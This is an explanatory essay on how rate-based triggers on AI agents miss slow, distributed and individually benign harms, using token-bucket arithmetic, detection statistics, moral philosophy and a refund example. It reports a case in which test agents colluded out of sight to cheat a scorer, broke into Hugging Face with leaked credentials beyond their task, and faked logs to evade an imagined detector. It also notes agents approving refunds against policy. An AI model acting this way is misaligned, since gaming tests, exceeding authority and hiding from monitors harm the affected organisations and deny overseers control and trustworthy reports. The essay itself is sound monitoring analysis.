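# Slow, distributed and individually benign failures that rate-based triggers on AI agents miss

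## Rate limits, spike detectors and circuit breakers for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, with little human input between them. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The tools are software that the agent's operator (the company or person running it) has connected to it, such as a web browser, a code editor, a billing database or a payment service. Agents act quickly and often with nobody watching, so many operators add automatic safeguards called rate-based triggers. These count activity over a short stretch of time, the window, and slow or stop the agent when the count gets too high. They catch some failures very well, but they miss harm that builds up over months, comes from many agents at once, or consists of steps that each look harmless.

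*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts by calling a tool, observes the result, and repeats. An agent reconciling a ledger might read the entries, find a mismatch, look up the bank record, write a correction, and check whether the totals now agree. If they don't, it starts another round. Most of these actions are API calls, or requests from one program to another, and many of them cost money.

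An operator can run many copies of the same agent design, and each copy works from its own context and behaves as a separate agent. An operator running thousands of agents might have one coding agent per programmer, a few hundred more reading insurance claims, and others answering customers, all producing logs that no person reads line by line. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes companies moving within a year from AI that advises people to distributed systems that make API calls and adjust live software on their own. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or almost 90 agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues. Population here means all the agents whose combined effect is in question, whoever runs them.

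### Why operators want automatic triggers

The most obvious reason for these controls is the speed at which agents act. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from Mandiant's report about an agent reconciling a financial-services company's accounts. With no attacker involved, the agent hit a corrupted value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. It made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

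Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitoring that halts an agent or passes the problem to a person while the agent is still working. It argues that agents need more of this monitoring when their actions have higher stakes or are harder to undo, and when they have more freedom to choose and combine tools. An agent that can send payments or delete records needs a lot of monitoring, while a scheduling assistant probably needs little. The report also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm operators with alarms or miss the failures that matter.

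An alarm also has to trigger a response. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) notes that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify the customer, while a separate hard limit makes further requests fail. Plumb's *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (2026) reports a survey in which 21% of enterprises could not stop runaway agent spending in real time.

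### The token bucket

A rate limit caps how many actions one agent or account may take in a set time. A common way to enforce one is the token bucket. For example, a bucket might hold at most 10 tokens and start full. Each request uses one token. New tokens arrive at 5 per second, and any that arrive when the bucket is full are discarded. If the bucket is empty when a request arrives, the limiter rejects the request.

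*Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents, lists a default bucket of 10 tokens, refilled at five per second, for new or untrusted agents. Each request uses one token. If such an agent sends 14 requests at once, ten go through and four fail. A second later the bucket holds five tokens, so five more requests can pass. If the agent keeps sending requests faster than the bucket refills, five per second go through from then on. A bucket of size *b* with refill rate *r* lets through at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* seconds, which here means 310 in the first minute and 432,010 in the first day.

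An agent that spaces its requests evenly, at five per second or fewer, never has one rejected, however long it runs. After a burst empties the bucket, two seconds without requests refill it, and its level then no longer shows that the burst happened.

Microsoft's default settings, which operators can change, give more trusted agents bigger buckets. A standard agent's bucket holds 40 tokens and refills at 20 per second. The limiter can also take several tokens for a demanding action. The version for web services sends a rejected agent the number of seconds to wait, and issues a warning once an agent has used 80% of its capacity.

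### The spike detector

A rate limit applies the same ceiling at all times. A spike detector raises an alarm when a measurement jumps far above its normal level, called the baseline. The baseline may be a fixed number, or the detector may keep updating it from recent data.

How far a reading must be from the baseline to count as a spike depends on how much the readings normally vary. This variation is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose an agent makes 14, 18, 18, 18, 20, 20, 24 and 28 calls in eight successive minutes. The mean is 20. The squared distances are 36, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 16 and 64, which average 16, so the standard deviation is 4. A detector with the common setting of three standard deviations above the baseline raises an alarm above 20 + 3 × 4 = 32 calls a minute, so a minute with 31 calls would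 not trigger it.

The threshold of three standard deviations is a compromise to limit false alarms. If the counts follow a bell curve, an ordinary minute exceeds it about once in 740 times. Checking every minute produces roughly two false alarms a day for one agent and nearly two thousand for a thousand agents, and someone has to review them. Real agent traffic probably produces more, since agents tend to sit idle and then get busy when a task arrives. So operators are under steady pressure to raise the threshold. The detector also judges each minute separately, unlike CUSUM, a detector that adds up small deviations until their sum crosses a threshold.

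Microsoft's toolkit measures spikes as multiples of the baseline rather than in standard deviations. It divides the agent's call rate over a sliding window, 60 seconds in the tutorial's examples, by the expected rate. If the agent is calling functions above its privilege level, the detector multiplies the result by the size of the gap, up to three. A score of 2 is low severity, 5 is medium, 10 is high and 20 is critical. The agent in the example above, with its baseline of 20 calls a minute, would reach low severity at 40 calls a minute and high severity at 200. This is much more lenient than a threshold of three standard deviations.

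### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker automatically slows or halts agents once a threshold is crossed. The name comes from the household switch that cuts the current when too much flows, and stock exchanges use the same term for rules that pause trading after a sharp fall.

In Microsoft's toolkit, the spike detector supplies the circuit breaker's threshold. When an agent's score reaches 10, the breaker trips and marks the agent as blocked. The agent stays blocked until a human operator investigates and resets the breaker, which clears the record of recent calls. The tutorial's worked example also connects the breaker to a kill switch, which ends the agent and rolls back any half-finished jobs, such as a software release.

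How a circuit breaker resets is important but easy to overlook. An automatic reset may restart the same loop, while a breaker that a person has to reset may leave a harmless agent, and any business that depends on it, idle overnight.

### Mostly one agent at a time

The toolkit keeps a separate bucket for each agent. In the tutorial's example, one agent uses up its tokens and gets a rejection, while a second carries on unaffected. The breaker also has one switch per agent and session. This is sensible because the operator of a thousand agents doesn't want one faulty agent to stop the other 999. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend hard limits on the rate of actions, on tool use and on cumulative consumption "per agent or per orchestration", an orchestration being a group of agents working on one job under common direction.

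Some limits do cover more than one agent. The web-service version of Microsoft's limiter adds a global token bucket, which by default allows 100 requests per second across all agents, alongside the limit of 10 per second for each agent. A request needs a token from both buckets. Ten agents at full speed can drain the global bucket, and so can a thousand agents making slightly more than one request every ten seconds. But the bucket measures only total traffic, so it protects the servers from overload without distinguishing harmful traffic from ordinary heavy use. The spending caps that Guildwise HQ describes apply to a project, a workspace or a whole organisation. They track total spending over a month, so they help limit bills but do little about harms that cost the operator nothing.

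### Proposals for whole populations

Some researchers want breakers that respond to what a population is doing. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, work from Google DeepMind, start from the worry that very general capabilities could first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which has them alone. They propose that agents trade services inside a controlled market, and that the market have circuit breakers. Three of the triggers they list are:

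- a rapid increase in the frequency of transactions between agents;
- one group of agents taking an abnormal share of some resource;
- the rate at which new tools appear in the network.

The mildest tier of response raises transaction costs or imposes rate limits on particular fast-moving agents or sub-markets, and the most severe pauses all non-essential agent activity. After a halt, the anomaly is analysed, and full operation resumes once the overseers have classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

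Transaction frequency and the appearance of new tools are rates, so triggers on them work like a token bucket at a larger scale. A fixed threshold on a group's share of a resource would still trip when the group became dominant, even if that took a year and involved no sudden jump. The proposal names indicators but gives no numbers for them, and it concerns a future, highly connected network of agents more than today's. Tomašev and colleagues also allow that the capabilities they worry about might grow continuously, in which case thresholds may need to be combined with trend monitoring.

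In August 2026, Reid and colleagues proposed "population-scale monitoring with tiered circuit breakers" for environments that several organisations share. They are concerned about many agents responding to the same signal in the same way, such as thousands of shopping agents switching supplier together after a small price cut. The monitoring would measure switching across marketplaces and other correlations between agents' actions, then trigger pauses or rate limits. They class this as a recovery control, which limits a failure already under way. It needs shared instruments because even an organisation with a perfect view of its own agents can't observe the wider pattern. They report that there are no agreed conventions yet for halting agents across platforms on the open internet.

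### What the triggers do well

The $50,000 accounting loop made 15,000 calls in an hour, or a little over four per second. Microsoft's default limit for a standard agent is 20 per second, so at the loop's pace the token bucket would have let every call through. A spike detector with an expected rate of 10 calls per second, as in one of the tutorial's examples, would not have triggered either.

The tutorial also gives 0.1 calls per second as an example of an expected rate, which is perhaps more realistic for an agent that checks ledgers. At that setting, the breaker trips once 60 calls fall inside a 60-second window, ten times the baseline. The loop would have reached that limit in about 14 seconds and cost around $200 at the average price per call. The breaker is therefore very effective at stopping runaway loops, provided someone has worked out the normal call rate for that particular agent.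 Reid and colleagues call the choice of thresholds "non-trivial".

In a retry storm, a closely related failure, a service goes down, its clients repeat their requests, and the repeats add to the load that keeps it down. A developer's account on DZone, a website for programmers, describes a similar case in which a shop's agent sent so many requests to an outside company's API that the company's rate limits cut off the whole integration. The shop's checkout was down for 90 minutes on a Friday afternoon. The rate limits protected the outside company, but the shop had no limit of its own on the agent, and one could have absorbed the burst before everyone else lost the connection.

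In fast cascades, where one agent's bad output becomes the next agent's input, rate-based controls help mainly by giving people time to step in. If the number of affected agents doubles every second, one becomes about a thousand in ten seconds, too fast for a human to intervene. If a limit on hand-offs slows each doubling to a minute, the same spread takes ten minutes. Direct evidence is much scarcer for cascades than for loops, and the case for circuit breakers relies on experience from financial markets.

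The triggers catch loops, storms and cascades because each pushes some count well above normal within seconds or minutes. Suppose instead that the accounting agent had made its usual 20 calls a minute but posted a few dollars to the wrong account in every batch. Its bucket would have stayed close to full, its spike score around 1, and its breaker would never have tripped. How much harm can agents do while all of these readings stay normal?

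## What "slow", "distributed" and "individually benign" mean

Harm that leaves a trigger's readings normal can be slow, distributed, individually benign, or several of these at once. A monitor that handles one of these properties may not handle the others, so it helps to define them separately.

### Three separate properties

We can represent the harm as a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each time window. Each cell holds the harm that one agent added during one window, and the cells add up to the total harm.

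A harm is slow if no single time window (column) contains much of the total, and distributed if no single agent (row) did much of it. If one agent adds one unit of harm a day for a thousand days, the harm is slow but not distributed, because it is all in one row. A thousand agents that each add one unit in the same minute cause a distributed harm that is not slow, because it is all in one column.

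An action is individually benign if it gives no sufficient reason for alarm when judged alone. The amounts in the grid don't settle this, because the harm an action does may be much larger or smaller than its appearance suggests.

Each property can occur without the other two:

- Slow only: an agent that manages a clinic's records deletes one patient's file every night without permission. Anyone who saw a single deletion would be alarmed, and one agent makes them all, but it takes two years to lose about 700 files.
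- Distributed only: a thousand agents each send one death threat to the same journalist within a minute.
- Individually benign only: in one afternoon, an agent answers five questions from one user about where a certain woman works, which gym she goes to, when her class ends, where she parks and which way she drives home. Each answer is public and dull, but together they tell a stalker where to wait.

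A failure can be all three at once. Suppose several thousand farms share an underground water supply and use AI agents to control their irrigation pumps. On dry days, each agent runs its pump a few minutes longer, well within the farm's licence. Eight years later, the wells start to run dry.

Whether a harm is "slow" or "distributed" depends on how the observer measures it. A harm that takes an afternoon is slow relative to a spike detector's 60-second window but fast relative to a monthly spending cap. A harm spread evenly over 90 agents is small for each agent, but it is concentrated in one person if that person owns all 90, as the average owner on Moltbook does.

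### Three senses of "individually benign"

An action can give no reason for alarm, in the additive sense, because it does no noticeable harm by itself, even though many such actions together do. The irrigation pumps are an example. Studying one farm more closely won't help, because there is nothing more to find. The useful evidence is a total, such as the water level or the combined pumping of all the farms.

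An action is benign in the complementary sense if it is harmless without the other actions that complete it. The five answers about the woman's routine are benign in this way, and so were many of the tasks that attackers gave an AI model in a 2025 espionage campaign. Counting the questions is of little use because there are only five. To recognize that they belong together, an observer needs records that connect them to the same user or target.

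In the hidden sense, the action is harmful by itself, but the observer lacks the information to see that. Suppose an agent pays an invoice after a fraudster has changed the supplier's bank details. That one payment does all the damage, but the agent's log shows an ordinary transfer. The observer needs more information about that payment, perhaps from a phone call to the supplier or a record of who changed the details.

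Confusing these properties can easily lead to the wrong remedy. When the accounting agent misposts a few dollars in every batch, one comparison with the bank's record would expose each error, even though the slow harm suggests watching for a trend. Where single actions can be checked more closely, doing so will often take less work than aggregate monitoring, which combines evidence over time, over agents, or both before a decision is made.

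### Can an imperceptible contribution be wrong?

The additive sense raises an old problem in moral philosophy. If no single pump makes a noticeable difference, has any farm done something wrong, and does anyone have grounds to restrain that farm's agent?

The best-known version of the problem is the harmless torturers in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers inflicts severe pain on one victim. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of a thousand instruments, one for every victim. The victims suffer the same severe pain as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

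Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly. In his view, an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also accepted that a harm can be real even if it is too small to notice. If so, each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms, which add up to as much harm as one torturer did in the old days.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that this second answer works for pain, because it is hard to see how pain could get worse without feeling any worse. Kagan wants to condemn the acts by their own expected results alone, and begins with cases that have a trigger point. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1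 chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one bird for each bird sold. In general, if *n* people act and one of the acts triggers a harm of size *B*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*.

The calculation depends on the shopper not knowing the total. If 67 people buy a chicken, no single purchase matters, because the butcher would order two crates for 66 customers as well. If exactly 50 people buy one, each of them could have prevented the second crate by staying away. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knew that 66 others would buy that day could buy a 67th chicken without doing any expected harm. Similarly, the expected harm of one more action by an AI agent can depend heavily on a total that no single agent sees.

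Kagan argues that the torturers case has a trigger point, although it seems to have none. A machine with 1,000 switches sends current through a victim, and each switch seems to add too little for the victim to notice. With no switches on, the victim answers "no" when asked "Are you in pain?" If one more switch never changed how the victim feels, the answer would still be "no" with all 1,000 on. But by then the victim is in agony and answers "yes". So at least one switch must change how the victim feels, and a torturer who doesn't know which one risks causing that change. Kagan concludes that these are all trigger cases, some with one large trigger and others with many small ones.

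Kagan also explains why people overlook the small steps. A victim might report mild discomfort 10 times in 100 at one setting and 11 times in 100 at the next. Settings 66 and 67 might feel identical when the victim compares them directly, though only 67 feels different from no current at all. Similarly, a detector that compares each reading with the previous one can miss a change that would be obvious against a fixed baseline.

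The philosopher Julia Nefsky disputes the claim that there is always a trigger. In a summary of her work in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) argues that in some of these cases an individual act has no chance of making a difference. A village may ruin its lake by overfishing even though no particular fish was one too many, because "too few fish to recover" is a vague condition. Nefsky doesn't conclude that taking the extra fish is fine. She thinks a good answer has to show that an act can play a useful or harmful part even where it makes no difference to the outcome. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2013) argues instead that the vagueness is in people's descriptions of the lake, not the lake itself, and that taking each fish either does a little damage or carries a small risk of doing a lot.

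Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, tries to avoid the dispute about vagueness by comparing two lotteries. The first gives the victim a power level chosen at random from 0 to 999. The second adds one level to the same draw, giving a level from 1 to 1,000. If one extra level never makes the victim worse off, the second lottery leaves the victim no worse off on any draw, so it should be permissible to swap the first for the second. But both lotteries give the same chance of each level from 1 to 999, and the second replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort (level 0) with a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort (level 1,000), which is clearly worse. So the defence "my act made no difference, and is therefore permissible" must contain a mistake.

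This seems to be the best reply to the torturers' excuse, because it doesn't require identifying the switch that does the damage. As Elga acknowledges, it doesn't address people who admit that their act might make a difference but think the chance is too small to matter. An operator can act without settling that question. An ammeter on Kagan's machine would register every switch, including the ones the victim can't feel. Similarly, a regulator can limit pumping by its measured effect on the water table without first proving that any one farm did wrong.

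### Totals that nobody chooses

The torturers know what they are contributing to, but *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) is about totals that nobody chooses. One of its examples, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), is the passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s the railway was the only way to reach Ithaca reliably in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line lost too much revenue and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who had been avoiding it.

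Each traveller decided only how to make one trip. Only the company decided whether Ithaca should have a railway, and it had to make that one decision from ticket sales. Everyone acted sensibly and, on Kahn's account, they reached a result that no one preferred. Dismay at losing the railway is weak evidence of that, since people who miss it might still have refused to pay what it cost to run.

The company in this case could already see its total revenue falling, so a chart of the decline would have added no information. The travellers had no way to act on that total, or to pay a little to keep the line available for bad weather. AI agents booking the quickest trip for each customer would produce the same result, and probably sooner, because copies of one design tend to make the same choice.

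### Planned and unplanned harm

A harm is planned if some party, whether a person or an AI agent, chooses the steps with their total effect in mind. The torture was planned in this sense, because somebody arranged the switches so that no single press would be perceptible, but nobody arranged the journeys to Ithaca.

The distinction between planned and unplanned cases matters because only a planner adapts to the detector. A fraudster who learns of a new check has a reason to change tactics, whereas farm pumps keep responding to the weather as before when a water authority starts adding up their total pumping. If a detector caught 90% of unplanned cases last year, it will probably catch a similar share next year, as long as conditions stay similar. For planned cases, last year's figure is likely to be too high an estimate.

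Planned harm leaves some evidence that unplanned harm lacks. The parts of a plan have to fit together, so there may be shared instructions, messages between agents, or one account that pays for all the agents. The falling water table has no coordinator, so an investigator who looks for one may wrongly conclude that nothing is going on.

### A hard case: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident involved hundreds of agents, but it only partly fits the definitions in this section.

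The fullest independent account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal software store. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the test's automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

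The work was clearly distributed. Agents divided it into "lanes", handed unfinished research to successors, and reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. The harm was less evenly spread. One agent found the working Hugging Face credentials, and another was the first to run its own commands on the company's servers. The decisive steps are therefore in only a few of the many grid rows that contain some of the work.

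The Hugging Face incident was slow only in its early stages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12, two months before the attack. But the break-in took about three days, and on July 11 the share of agents on the message board who were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Activity had also spiked on July 4, when so many agents were using the software store that it crashed, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation the next day. A rate-based trigger on the store could have detected that spike.

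The actions were not individually benign either. The agents used leaked credentials and uploaded malicious datasets, and they often recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Only some of the early steps, such as leaving a note to ask about a missing file, would have looked innocent on their own.

The monitors that might have caught these actions weren't running. About 5% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and OpenAI had intentionally turned off the classifiers that screen its cybersecurity work. Wijk and colleagues think those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, though their investigation wasn't meant to assess safeguards. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had never extended them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the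 version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this estimate benefits from hindsight and may be generous. If monitors that check agents one at a time would have caught the attack, the incident is weak evidence about harms that such monitors miss.

It is better evidence about planners, because the agents were adapting to a detector that did not exist. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions, so they worked on ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them apparently small tests.

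The incident also shows how a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the agents' communication meant. To put the evidence together afterwards, Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in API credits to have AI agents analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

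### Four ways small actions add up

The grid works well when harms accumulate over time or across agents. It works less well when the harm comes from combining the parts of one task, because no cell contains the combination. It also fails when agents react to one another, since the effect of one agent's action depends on what the others do. For example, pricing algorithms that follow each other's prices can keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. One harm can involve several of these patterns at once, as in the case of the irrigation pumps.

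| How the actions add up | What happens | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | Small effects of one agent accumulate across many windows | An accounting agent misplaces a few dollars in every batch for a year | A running total, compared with a fixed baseline |
| Over agents | Many agents each add a little to the same quantity | Thousands of irrigation pumps lower the water table | A total for the whole population |
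| As parts of one task | Actions that are harmless apart become harmful in combination | Five public facts reveal where a woman will be alone | Records that connect the parts to one user or target |
| Through interaction | Agents respond to one another and produce a result that none would produce alone | Pricing algorithms follow each other's prices upwards | The joint outcome, and how each agent responds to the others |

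## The argument that per-agent rate triggers must miss these harms

The argument that per-agent rate triggers must miss slow, distributed and individually benign harm has four premises:

1. Each trigger measures one agent at a time.
2. It discards everything outside its window.
3. It counts activity, not harm.
4. Its threshold has to be well above normal variation, or it would raise alarms constantly.

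A trigger that receives the same readings in two situations must respond the same way to both. If one is harmless and the other is a disaster, the trigger will either miss the disaster or halt harmless work. Measuring one agent, discarding old data and counting activity all create such pairs, and a high threshold creates more.

This makes "must" sound like a theorem. But the premises describe how operators usually build triggers, and operators can build them differently.

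### A refund example

A hypothetical retailer has 10,000 customer-service agents. Each may grant up to 100 refunds a day but normally grants about 40, all of them justified. After someone rewrites the returns policy and leaves one sentence ambiguous, each agent also grants three unjustified $20 refunds a day.

Each agent now loses the retailer $60 a day, which is easy to overlook. Together the agents lose 10,000 × 3 × $20 = $600,000 a day, or $54 million in 90 days. The three unjustified refunds take up 3% of each agent's limit of 100, and a typical agent issues 43 refunds a day in total, less than half the limit.

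Real systems have made similar mistakes. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that IBM executive Suja Viswesan described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In another case, a drinks maker's AI system didn't recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

The most harm that a population can do under a rate limit is a simple product. Let *N* agents each take at most *r* actions a day for *T* days, and let *h* be the most harm that any one action can do. Then the total harm *H* has an upper bound:

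*H* ≤ *N* × *r* × *T* × *h*

For the retailer, this is 10,000 × 100 × 90 × $20 = $1.8 billion. The rate limit caps *r* but not the other three factors. If the retailer doubles the number of agents, or takes 180 days to notice the fault instead of 90, the losses double even though no agent's rate changes. To hold the worst case to $100,000 with the rate limit alone, the retailer would have to allow each agent only one refund every 180 days.

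Other controls can limit the other factors. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on how many sub-agents run at once, and time limits after which an agent shuts down. A maximum refund would limit *h*. But shutting down old agents wouldn't shorten this fault, because their replacements would read the same policy. Even with all four factors limited, the ceiling may be much too high to be useful, as $1.8 billion is.

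The formula can also mislead if *h* depends on the size of the population. In the simulated financial societies of *WolfSociety* (2026), the number of harmful agents needed to cause a collective failure rose more slowly than the population, so the share needed fell as the society grew. If the number rose with the square root of the population, for instance, a collective failure in a society 100 times larger would take only 10 times as many harmful agents. Real markets may behave differently, but an estimate of *h* from a trial with a few dozen agents could easily be too low for a deployment with thousands.

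### Separate agents and short windows

If only one of the retailer's agents misread the policy, the company would lose $60 a day, hardly enough to justify an investigation. That agent's trigger would get the same readings as it does when all 10,000 agents have the fault. No setting of the trigger can distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the behavior of the other 9,999 agents.

But operators don't have to count by agent. *Rate Limit Hierarchy Collapse*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends separate limits for each customer organisation, each user, each request together with everything it sets off, and each tool. In its opening example, one user's request starts 47 workers that share a single rate limit, and other users' requests are rejected as a result. A limit on the original request and all its workers together would contain the problem.

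*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how purchases that each pass a check can together break a limit when nobody keeps a total. A company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and up to $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each one passes the check on single purchases, but the day's total is $270. A running total easily catches this if the purchases all come from one account. If they come from three, the company also needs a linking key, an identifier such as a payment card that joins the separate records. The paper relies on illustrative cases rather than measurements, but its main point is a logical one. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help, because no single purchase breaks the daily limit.

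Even with complete records, an investigator may not be able to identify a single responsible agent. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. In such cases, the investigator can attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group.

Short windows cause a similar problem. An agent's readings on day 90 of the refund fault look just like those on day 1, although the retailer has lost $54 million by then. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, partly solves this by comparing each payment with the agent's daily, weekly and monthly budgets before approving it. It also counts money reserved for payments still in progress, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the last of the budget.

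A monthly budget still needs room for ordinary variation. If justified refunds also average $20, each of the retailer's agents normally pays out $24,000 in 30 days. The fault adds $1,800, or 7.5%, for a total of $25,800. A budget with a 10% margin would be $26,400, so the faulty agent could stay under it every month.

However, long windows have a statistical advantage because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. If the daily number of refunds has a standard deviation of 6 and days are independent, the 90-day total has a standard deviation of 6 × √90, or about 57. The 270 extra refunds then put the total 4.7 standard deviations above normal. A detector with a 90-day window and a reliable baseline would probably find the fault in most agents, but only after the $54 million was gone. A detector that keeps a running sum, such as CUSUM, can find it sooner.

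A check can also come too early. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer sends any account with more than $250,000 in recent losses to a manager. An account with $210,000 passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the insurer doesn't repeat the check and issues an automatic quote on an account with $285,000 in losses. Kurady and colleagues want monitors to keep the full record and recompute such totals from it. The storage and time this requires grow with the length of the record.

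### Counting activity instead of harm

A counter records a $20 refund as one action and $20, whether or not the customer deserves it. The retailer's 43 refunds a day could all be justified in a busy week.

Operators can often count something closer to the harm. *Rate Limit Hierarchy Collapse* points out that a request of 12,000 tokens uses 60 times as much budget as one of 200, though a request counter counts each as one. Counting tokens fixes that, and *AESP* counts money, which is better still when the harm is overspending. For the retailer, money is still only a rough measure of the harm, because it owes most of what it pays out in refunds.

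The gap is easy to miss in practice. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a forum for Shopify's shop software, a developer lists the protections planned for a refund agent: a cap on each refund, an automatic pause after a streak of errors, and a receipt for every action. The retailer's unjustified refunds are far below the cap, and they wouldn't count as errors because the payment software works correctly every time. Only the receipts would help, if someone compared them with the returns policy.

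Activity figures may even look good while the harm is happening. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that take work from a shared queue full of corrupted messages. Throughput looks excellent because the agents process the messages quickly, but the quality of every agent's work falls. A monitor would have to check the quality of individual messages to find the problem.

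### The false-alarm squeeze

Even when activity rises with harm, a small rise can be hard to tell from chance. An operator might run the usual three-standard-deviation test on each agent only once an hour, flagging both unusually high and unusually low counts. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 27 in 10,000 ordinary readings fall outside these limits, as Maghsoodloo explains in university notes on quality control. Ten thousand agents would therefore produce about 27 false alarms an hour, or 648 a day.

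The operator could raise the threshold until the whole population produced only one false alarm a day. With 240,000 tests a day (10,000 agents × 24 hours), only one ordinary reading in 240,000 could cross it, which requires a threshold of about 4.6 standard deviations. In general, wider limits reduce false alarms but detect genuine changes more slowly, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.

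The delay before an alarm can be very long. A detector's average run length is the mean number of observations before it raises an alarm, measured in hours when the tests are hourly. The table gives the average run length for one agent whose call count rises and stays higher.

| Size of the rise, in standard deviations | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 155 hours | about 48,000 hours (5.5 years) |
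| 1 | 44 hours | about 6,300 hours (9 months) |
| 2 | 6 hours | about 215 hours (9 days) |
| 3 | 2 hours | about 18 hours |

JMP Community, a forum for users of a statistics program, publishes the figures for rises of 0.5 and 1 at the lower threshold. The other figures follow from the same bell curve.

Operators can also add tests for patterns, such as a long run of readings on one side of the baseline. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that a standard set of eight tests detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 10 readings instead of about 44. But false alarms become 4.2 times as frequent, which would mean about 113 an hour for 10,000 agents. Most of these tests use several past readings, so they work partly by giving the trigger a longer memory.

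A daily test suits the retailer better than an hourly one because each agent grants only a refund or two per hour. With a standard deviation of 6 refunds a day, three extra daily refunds are a rise of half a standard deviation. At a threshold of three standard deviations, an agent would go an average of 155 days without an alarm.

Some agents would trip the trigger much sooner by chance. On an ordinary day, 10,000 agents produce about 27 false alarms. With the fault, they produce about 64 alarms on the first day, so "must miss" is too strong. But an investigator who opens one of these alarms will typically find an agent that granted about 60 refunds, nearly all of them justified, and will probably dismiss it as another false alarm. Someone who counted the alarms would notice that they had more than doubled, but counting them already pools evidence from many agents.

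### Tighter limits and population caps

If agents normally grant 40 refunds a day, a limit of 100 looks careless. Why not lower it to 40?

The limit blocks justified and unjustified refunds alike. If unjustified requests arrive at random times, an agent that stops at 40 refunds refuses the last three requests of the day, and about 93% of the requests refused this way are justified. To halve its losses with such a limit, the retailer would have to halve all its refunds, refusing about 200,000 justified requests a day to stop 15,000 unjustified ones.

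Researchers who work on containing faulty agents face the same choice between stopping too much and stopping too little, which *Airlock* (2026) calls an "all-or-nothing trade-off between safety and availability". Its system tries to avoid the trade-off by recording how actions and data depend on one another, so that it can cut off the affected parts and leave the rest running. This may work well once someone knows where the fault is, but a lower rate limit doesn't provide that information.

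A cap on the total across all agents is better because it catches a distributed surge that the separate limits miss. The retailer's agents normally grant 400,000 refunds a day, so the company might cap the total at 500,000. If every agent doubled its refunds to 80 a day, none would reach its own limit of 100, but the total would reach the cap well before the end of the day.

It doesn't catch the original fault, which raises the total only to 430,000. A spike detector on the total might catch it if demand were steady enough. But a shop's refunds can easily rise by 7.5% after a holiday or a bad batch of shoes, and the total doesn't show the cause.

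Population caps also have drawbacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends a central monitor that enforces global budgets, because it can prevent cascades of redundant tool calls. The survey also warns that such controls can limit agents' ability to work in parallel and may create a single point of failure. When the retailer's cap trips, customers of all 10,000 agents must wait, including those whose agents are working properly.

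### Buying time

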